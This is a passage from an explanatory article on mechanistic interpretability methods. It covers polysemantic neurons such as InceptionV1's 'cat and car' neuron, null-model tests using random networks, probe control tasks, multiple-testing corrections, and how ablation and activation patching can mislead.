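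Tigges and colleagues mainly describe strong activations, because removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. For most purposes, a description of the remaining activations covers most of what matters. But errors could still be large on rare inputs, so a claim that a neuron is never involved in some rare behaviour needs a direct test.

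### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known dispute over a label concerns neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the neuron as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account published by Astral Codex Ten in 2023, quotes a description that also includes cat legs. The label "cats" has poor recall because it misses the cars. The broader label "cats or cars" describes the responses but doesn't explain why they belong together.

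The usual explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) starts by observing that some neurons match clean features of the input, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Astral Codex Ten illustrates superposition with two neurons that store five concepts as the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring concepts point in directions 72° apart. The network can check for a concept by measuring how far the activations extend in its direction. When only one concept is present, this score is the cosine of the angle between that concept's direction and the one being checked. If only concept 1 is present, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31, and the other two concepts score −0.81, so the network can tell which one is there. If concepts 1 and 3 are both present, their contributions add, so each scores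 only 0.19, while concept 2, which is absent, scores 0.62. The scheme therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. A single neuron that lies along the direction of concept 1 also looks polysemantic, because it has positive activations for three of the five concepts.

On this account, the features for cats and cars share a neuron because they seldom interfere with each other, so there is no point in looking for a common meaning. Researchers first have to separate the overlapping features, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders.

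Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped create this account but rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes, he describes opening a grid of the neuron's images that he had seen hundreds of times and wondering for a few seconds what single thing they might show. He concluded that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". He says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each of which detects one pose across cars, dogs and other objects.

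News reports list more images that fit. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also reacts to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes the neuron as detecting pointed objects and reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it.

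Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics reports that the new version says the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training that extend its earlier ones. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

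The V shape is a small part of the essay's case against superposition, and other parts are more direct. *Zoom In* also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he never saw a second example. He also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If smaller networks pack features more tightly, their neurons should mix more unrelated things. Instead, he found that their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. These experiments could have contradicted him, which makes them better evidence than the reinterpretation of a single neuron. But he describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and other groups need to repeat the experiments with their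 own criteria for what counts as unrelated.

### Why 1.7% and 90% do not measure the same thing

| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons | about 1.7% interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL | about 70% with one main meaning |
| Cammarata, 2026 (preliminary) | neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | about 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2% to 4% not yet understood |

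Cammarata started the OpenAI project that produced the first figure. As thezvi points out, that figure and the 90% are not directly comparable, so the large difference between them is not a reliable measure of progress. They come from different models and count different things. The Qwen audit counts poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with one job at each end counts as two successes, even if the jobs are unrelated.

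The 2023 project and the newer audits also measured different things. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and the description was scored by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. A poor score could mean that the neuron was hard to describe or that GPT-4 had described it badly. So even the project's most generous measure did not estimate how many neurons have a describable meaning. The newer audits test whether a neuron has one main meaning, and the result depends on how broad a meaning may be. Cammarata writes in a footnote that the share of such neurons varies with how one treats weak activations and what one views as "one thing". When he examined smaller sets more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

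The new GPT-2 XL audit is the fairest comparison because it keeps the model fixed. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Better tools and a looser criterion could each explain it, but the two percentages don't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers could score the old and new labels for the same 500 neurons with the same test, on text that neither method had used.

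Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His other objections would apply even if the labels were right. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with another neuron. According to Head Topics, he also thinks full understanding requires an account of how neurons combine into circuits.

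Goodfire's later paper partly answers the point about definitions. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published it on 10 November as a technical companion to the essay. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and agree that the label can depend on what counts as a single concept. They therefore classify a neuron's activity by the circuits it takes part in, and treat similarity between the texts that activate it as secondary. Most of the neurons they studied had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. This method replaces a judgement about meaning with a measurement, although someone still has to decide when two circuits differ enough to count as two roles.

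Evidence from outside Goodfire came on 23 November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study of what neurons in language models add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic label based on the inputs that activate the neuron did not include the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

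This supports the general view that many neurons are less polysemantic than they look. It is narrower than the claim that most neurons have one meaning, because it concerns only what a neuron contributes in a single instance. Neither study tested the neuron in InceptionV1.

### What would refute the V shape

Only some of the reported images help decide between the two readings. A fox's face looks much like a cat's, and the nose of a bullet train is the front of a vehicle, so someone who thought the neuron detected animal faces and vehicle fronts would have expected both. The flames and the pool table are better evidence because they have nothing to do with cats or cars. The original grid of images cannot count as a test, because the idea came from it.

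The dobermann is a more awkward example, because its long, tapering face could well be called V-shaped from some angles. The image could have counted as evidence for the V shape if the neuron had fired, but because it didn't, the face counts as something other than a V. To keep the activation from deciding how an image is classified, a researcher would have to define a V in advance, including its angle, size and direction, or have people who don't know the activations sort the images.

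The revised wording is also ambiguous. The neuron may fire on cats and cars only because they are V-shaped, or something about cats and cars may activate it in addition to the shape. Varying shape and content separately would distinguish these two claims from each other and from the 2020 interpretation.

| Image | Cats and cars (2020) | V shape only | V shape, plus cats and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
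| Cat with a pointed face | fires | fires | fires |
| The same cat, with its face edited to be round | fires | silent | fires more weakly |
| V-shaped flame or table corner | silent | fires | fires more weakly |
| Snail's shell | silent | silent | silent |

The first and last rows can't distinguish between the three claims, so adding more pointed cats and round shells wouldn't help. The edited cat is the most informative image. If rounding the face leaves the activation unchanged across many cats and cars, both versions of the V-shape reading are wrong. If other V-shaped objects usually don't activate the neuron, the label has poor precision, and "V shape" at best describes the cats and cars that do. The description that Astral Codex Ten quotes suggests also checking whether the cat legs that activate the neuron contain the same V. If they don't, the label doesn't cover them.

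People choose most test images from what occurs to them. Neuroscientists studying living brains have the same problem. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang says that the label "cat neuron" can be a trap, because researchers who rely on their own visual intuitions may miss what the neuron responds to most strongly. Wang and Carlos Ponce used neurons' responses to guide an image generator. The same could be done with 4e:55, and a search that excluded cats and cars would show whether V shapes still appear.

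### A common feature or a loosened label

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. It suggests that they all come from Italy. That might be a real discovery, or it might be the kind of link a clever person can find in almost any list after enough thought.

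Inputs that seem unrelated may share a genuine feature that the researcher doesn't recognize. A reader's comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics would see only a jumble of inputs. Cammarata asks himself how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns. This helps to find such features, but it also pushes every label towards more abstract wording, which fits more inputs.

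Widening a label to cover its exceptions can lower its precision. In the invented example of the "blue" neuron, ten firings fell outside the label. Suppose those passages are about the sea or sadness. Widening the label to "blue, the sea or sadness" accounts for all 50 firings and raises recall from 80% to 100%. But if the wider label applies to 400 of the 1,000 passages, precision falls from 40% to 12.5%. A real common feature would raise recall without such a loss, because it would also account for the passages where the neuron doesn't fire. If "made in Italy" is the right label, the neuron should not fire for German sports cars or French warships, but it should fire for Italian products that weren't on the original list.

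Another of Cammarata's examples passes a test of this kind. He found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". He kept the narrow label, and it correctly predicted something about the strange cases that he could not see when he wrote it. With the "diy" neuron, by contrast, he had to stretch the description at each step, from letters to an abbreviation to its meaning. The history may be accurate, and watching the neuron during training could confirm it. But "things related to 'iy'" predicts very little about which phrase will activate the neuron next, and listing the neuron's three related triggers would be more informative.

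Another useful measure is how easily people find common features where there are none. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this with random groups, and both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of them. For the V-shape neuron, a researcher could mix the top images of two unrelated neurons, show them to people who don't know where they came from, and ask what single thing the images share. If people answer as readily as Cammarata did, and their answers sound as good, then finding the V shape in a few seconds is no evidence for it, and the evidence has to come from the images collected afterwards.

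## Comparing with networks that contain no mechanism

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found points in the salmon's brain whose signals significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

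The paper did the equivalent with a BERT network that had random weights and so had learned nothing, using 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each layer, it tested whether any of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with the sentiment of the reviews. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but probes can beat chance on random networks by margins too large for such a correction to remove.

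A null model is a network or dataset known to lack the claimed mechanism. Researchers can test an interpretation by applying the same analysis to a null model as to the real network. If the analysis produces an equally good explanation for the null model, it is no evidence that the real network has the mechanism. Researchers have found such spurious explanations with most of the field's methods, including circuit discovery and causal abstraction.

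### Saliency maps from randomised networks

An early test of this kind concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. This eventually erased everything the networks had learned, so a map that explained their decisions should have changed completely. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without a trained network.

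Visual inspection was a poor way to judge the maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive stopped correlating with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks could only guess on new images, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer.

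The test's outcome also depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When a picture contains a single bird, a faithful map and an edge detector will both outline the bird, so the test can't distinguish them well. The 2018 result therefore refutes the claim that Guided Backprop's maps of those images reflected what the network had learned, but it doesn't show that the method never depends on the weights.

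### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn a task even if the network's activations contribute little. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a real task with a control task. In the real task, probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

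| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest is nearly as good at memorising random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is only weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting probe complexity at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

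Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy and write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. This is true only in a weak sense. High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe memorised the answers, but the information may have come straight from the input. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6, although the network had learned nothing about how words combine.

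On ELMo's second layer, the same probe reached 96.6%, 0.3 points more than on the untrained network, with a selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang infer from the selectivity that the probe relied less on recognising individual words than it had on the untrained network, and so must have used something that ELMo had learned. On their reading, the small gain in accuracy does not mean that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

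Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that prompts the language model itself for the labels. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective method in the study. The study's other experiments contradicted this. The researchers traced the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. Activations that identify each word clearly make the random tags easier to learn with any probe.

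Newer controls therefore target a particular alternative explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions. Position alone can't explain the average gap, which was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

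### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features per autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage had activated the feature.

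In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. When the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, the scores fell almost to chance, so not just any input produced high scores. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, consistent with an earlier finding that such scores can distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

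Unlike the features from trained networks, those from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. One fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its automatic label described nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks, where some features covered many tokens and still had accurate labels, but it stayed low in random networks. The average label score did not show this difference, so researchers who want to show that an autoencoder has found abstract features need to measure abstractness as well.

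A different null keeps the trained network and randomises the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and compared them with versions that had random parts. The headline results are close:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
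| Predicting a concept from its best features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches mostly come from a version that was only partly random. Its feature directions started at random but could turn during training, as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. A direction could therefore turn by about 37°, enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature it was originally unrelated to. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this version could still learn a great deal.

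Fixing the directions completely made more difference. In one comparison, the ordinary autoencoder accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations, the loosely random one for 79% and the completely fixed one for 58%. On editing facts, autoencoders with completely fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary ones. They matched ordinary ones at predicting concepts from a single feature, with both scoring 0.70 at one setting. That benchmark picks the best of 73,728 features, and some will match a concept by chance. A good score on it is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything, whereas reconstruction and editing scores do reflect some learning. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

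They also ran the opposite check, testing whether autoencoders find features that are present, on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features occurred more often than others, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed the data about equally well, accounting for 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) combines both checks. It includes autoencoders with random weights, one with shuffled feature directions, and a perfect one built from the true features of artificial data. A good benchmark should score the perfect one high and the broken ones low. One of the random autoencoders has about as many active features at a time as the trained one it replaces, so a benchmark can't separate the two just by counting active features.

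### Choosing a null and computing the result

A null model has to lack the claimed mechanism but share everything else that could produce the result.

| Null | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Could the architecture and the input text produce this result without any training? |
| Random layers with the trained token vectors | Is the information already in the token vectors? |
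| One reinitialised block of layers | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of the activations | Are these particular neurons special, or would any set of directions do? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the probe reach this score by fitting noise? |
| Early training checkpoint | Was the result there before the network could do the task? |

Rotating the activations preserves their distances and angles, so an ordinary linear probe will score about the same before and after, which makes the comparison useless. Rotation works better as a null for the claim that single neurons have meanings, because that claim depends on the choice of axes. A null can also be too easy to beat if it differs from the trained model in crude ways. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's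 than the model's original starting weights did.

The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on many null models and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of nulls scoring at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of nulls}}$$

The 1s count the trained network itself. If it were another draw from the null distribution, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first among 20 networks in total.

Suppose a probe predicts whether a sentence is in the past tense with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same probe averages 71% on 19 random networks, and none of them reaches 78%. Then p = (1 + 0)/(1 + 19) = 0.05. If one of them had reached 78%, p would be 0.10. The probe scores 28 points above chance, but random networks account for 21 of those points, so the effect to report is 7 points over the null. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, since it would still be 0.05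 if the probe had scored 99% instead of 78%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained sentiment probes on BERT and on 100 random copies of the network, using 1,000 sentences. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer.

The test is valid for any number of nulls, but with n nulls the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20. Rotations, shuffled labels and reinitialised blocks don't require retraining the network, so the test is practical even for large models.

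### Correcting for many tests

Suppose a researcher tests whether each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small responds to the ends of clauses, and in fact none of them does. At the 5% level, about seven heads will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the chance of even one false pass at or below 5%. The correction suits a claim about a particular head, but a p-value that small requires at least 2,879 null networks.

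Comparing only the best heads takes less compute. The researcher records the highest head score in each null network and compares the trained network's highest score with these. If it exceeds all 19, p is 0.05 for the whole search, because each null network's highest score was also picked from 144 heads. This works best if all the heads' scores are on a similar scale, since otherwise the highest score will usually come from the head whose scores vary most.

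The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and suits a list of candidates for further testing. The researcher ranks the heads from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05k/144$, and reports every head up to that rank. At rank 10, for example, the threshold is about 0.0035. On average, at most 5% of the reported heads will be false findings, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

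With all three methods, the researcher has to count every test they ran, including those left out of the paper. Someone who tried four kinds of probe on 12 layers has run 48 tests, even if the paper describes only one. With a null model, this means repeating the entire search on each random network, including the choice of the best probe.

### Structure that random networks inherit

The main objection to these tests is that a random network isn't empty. It receives real text, and much of the structure in that text survives random processing. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a token's vector is a sum of a few features plus some noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $z$ lists the strength of each feature, with most strengths near zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

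$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The strengths in $z$ stay the same, and only the directions change. An autoencoder that finds the new directions has found real features of the text. Layers in actual networks also apply non-linear functions, but in Heap and colleagues' experiments on word vectors, passing the vectors through a small random network made them look more like sums of a few features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports an experiment with place names on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. A linear probe on the model's token vectors explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude, and it still explained about 38% after the vectors had passed through random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the typical variation between random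 networks. This suggests that the trained layers added some geographical information, but most of what the probe read was already in the token vectors.

A positive result on a random network doesn't make the claim about the trained network false. Parts of speech are no easier to read from BERT's early layers than from random layers, so being able to read them isn't evidence that the early layers have learned to work them out. The early layers do still carry information about parts of speech, much of which comes from the words themselves.

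An interpretation can lose its evidence without being refuted. BERT's advantage over its random copies on sentiment grew in the later layers without reaching significance, but it might be detectable in a larger sample. To refute the claim that training added something, a researcher has to show that the difference between the trained network and its random copies is close to zero, with an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter.

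### Why passing is a low bar

Trained networks differ from random ones in many ways, and any of these differences could produce a higher score. For example, a probe meant to detect honesty might actually detect formality and still score higher on a trained network than on every random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, and a null model is a good check on only some of them.

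| Failure | Example | What a null model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A chance correlation in a small sample | Show how often chance produces such a result, if the analysis also corrects for the number of tests |
| Misspecification | A linear description of something that the network stores non-linearly | Little, because a poor description can still beat a random network |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits that fit equally well | Little, because both can beat a random network |
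| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Reporting that sentiment is decodable as evidence that the network computes it | Separate what the layers add from what was in the input, but not show that the network uses it |

The indirect object identification task shows how easy it can be to beat a fully random null. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" after "John gave a drink to" should average about zero. The correct claim that the Name Mover Heads copy names would beat this null, but so would the false claim that they mark the ends of clauses, because both predict the same effect from ablation. An early checkpoint that predicts some name at the end of the sentence, but not reliably the right one, would be a harder null. If the heads already had the same effect on the output at that stage, that effect could not be what enables the model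 to choose the right name.

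## Intervening on the network, and when the result misleads

Researchers can test what a component does by removing its contribution or by replacing it with the component's output on another input, as in the swap proposed for head 9.9.

Intervention experiments can hide a component's role or suggest one it doesn't have. Removing a component that contributes to the answer sometimes changes nothing, because other components compensate. An edit can also change the answer through activations that the network doesn't normally use.

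### Activation patching step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know which components of a language model carry the location of a landmark. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use this example to explain activation patching. In full, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
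2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace the component's activation with the saved one. The later layers then compute their outputs from the replacement.
4. Record the two logits again. If "Paris" has gained on "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

A change of one logit means little if the model was very confident and a lot if it was nearly undecided, so researchers usually normalise the result. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Makelov and colleagues start from the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". With $\Delta$ for this difference, the effect of a patch is

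$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}}}$$

An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means the two names are now equally likely. Above 100%, "John" is more likely. A negative effect means the patch made "Mary" even more likely relative to "John".

A patch with a 50% effect may not change any answers, because halving GPT-2 small's average logit difference still leaves "Mary" about 6 times as probable as "John". Makelov and colleagues therefore also report interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicts the other name.

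Papers normalise effects in different ways. The earlier formula for head 9.9 divides by the effect of rewriting the whole sentence. If the rewritten sentence exactly reverses the logit difference, an effect of 100% on Makelov and colleagues' scale is only 0.5 by that formula.

### Necessary and sufficient

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour worse. It is sufficient if its contribution alone can restore or change the behaviour with the rest of the network unchanged. Evidence that a component is necessary is not evidence that it is sufficient, or vice versa.

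| Experiment | If either head is enough | If the model needs both heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head in a normal run | No damage | Full damage |
| Ablate both heads, then restore one | Full repair | No repair |

A researcher who only ablates single heads will miss both heads in the middle column, and one who only restores single heads will miss both in the last column. The landmark experiment can show that one activation is sufficient to move the answer towards "Paris", but the model might recall the location just as well without that component.

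### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To remove a component's contribution, a researcher has to replace it with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose a head outputs 11 on past-tense sentences and 9 on present-tense sentences. Both tenses are equally common, and a later neuron stops working if it receives less than 5 from the head.

| Ablation | Replacement on a past-tense sentence | What it tests |
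|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the model needs the head's output at all, including the part that never varies |
| Mean | 10 | Whether the model needs what the output tells it about this sentence |
| Resample | 9 or 11, depending on the donor sentence | Whether the prediction changes when the head responds as if to another sentence |

Zero ablation disables the later neuron, and the researcher might wrongly blame the damage on the loss of tense information. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output, but the head never produces 10, and later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. Resample ablation uses only values the head does produce, but half of the donor sentences are also in the past tense and change nothing, while the other half give the model the wrong tense instead of removing the tense information.

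Resampling is noisy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) averaged over 15 donor prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between donors. The choice of donors also determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues used donors with different names but the same grammar, so a head that tracks only grammar would have seemed unimportant. A paper's report that it ablated a head is therefore incomplete unless it also says what replaced the head's output.

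### When removing a component changes nothing

Because GPT-2 small has Backup Name Mover Heads, someone who looked only at the model's answers after ablating the Name Mover Heads would underestimate what those heads normally do.

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute.

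They expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and measured how the direct effects of the later layers changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the top prediction than before. Many of the later MLP layers also changed. These layers had been pushing the top prediction down, and after the ablation they pushed less. With invented numbers, suppose the ablated layer had been adding 2.0 to the logit, the later attention layer now adds 1.2 more, and the MLP layers subtract 0.5 less. The total effect is

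$$-2.0 + 1.2 + 0.5 = -0.3$$

so the ablation shows only 15% of what the layer was contributing.

The developers trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. Dropout therefore can't explain the repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extends the finding to single attention heads and to text from the whole training distribution. The repair is incomplete, varies a lot between prompts and, according to the paper's abstract, sometimes overshoots. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by multiplying every ablation result by a fixed factor.

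Some of what looks like repair may be normal behaviour. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in intact models often partly reverse what the layer just before them added to the residual stream. This tendency appeared in five of seven model families, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, so the later layer cancels a fifth of the earlier one's contribution if the two are equally large. The size of the correction also depended on the size of the earlier contribution. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore remove part of the correction too, and the output will change less than the layer's direct effect suggests, even without a backup component. This pattern probably doesn't explain the Backup Name Mover Heads, because GPT-2 was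 one of the two families without it.

If ablating a component leaves the output unchanged, the result refutes the claim that the component is necessary for those inputs under that kind of ablation. The component may still contribute when it is present, because other parts of the model may compensate for its removal. Testing whether it contributes requires an experiment in which nothing else can compensate.

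Head 9.9's output at the last word is claimed to carry the name to the prediction. To test this, a researcher can replace that output only where it feeds directly into the logits, and hold every later component at its original activation so that the backup heads cannot respond. If the logits of the two names don't change, and the interval around the measured change is narrow enough to exclude any effect that would matter, the claim that the head writes the name directly to the output is wrong. The S-Inhibition Heads act through the Name Mover Heads, so the equivalent test changes only what the Name Mover Heads read from them and measures where the Name Mover Heads attend.

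Another option is to ablate the head together with its suspected backups. If ablating each one alone has little effect but ablating them together has a large one, they probably overlap in function. Removing more components tends to do more damage anyway, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing random sets of the same size. The direction of the difference also matters. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) grouped heads that tend to be active together and tested the groups by ablation. For one group in a model called OLMoE, the effect differed from that of random ablation by 5.64 standard deviations, but in the wrong direction. The paper counts this as evidence against treating such groups as circuits, though the group would have passed a significance test that ignored the sign.

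### A patch that creates its own pathway

Patching can also produce an effect in places where the network has no working mechanism. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction in activation space and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

A component whose activation is just two numbers can show this. The first equals the input, which is 1 or −1, but no later part of the network uses it. Later parts do use the second, but it is 0 on every input. The component therefore has no influence on the output, and replacing its whole activation with one from another input doesn't change the output.

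Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from the activation $a = (1,0)$ into the activation $b = (-1,0)$. The patch measures how far apart the two activations are along $v$ and moves $b$ by that distance:

$$b + \big((a-b)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,1)$$

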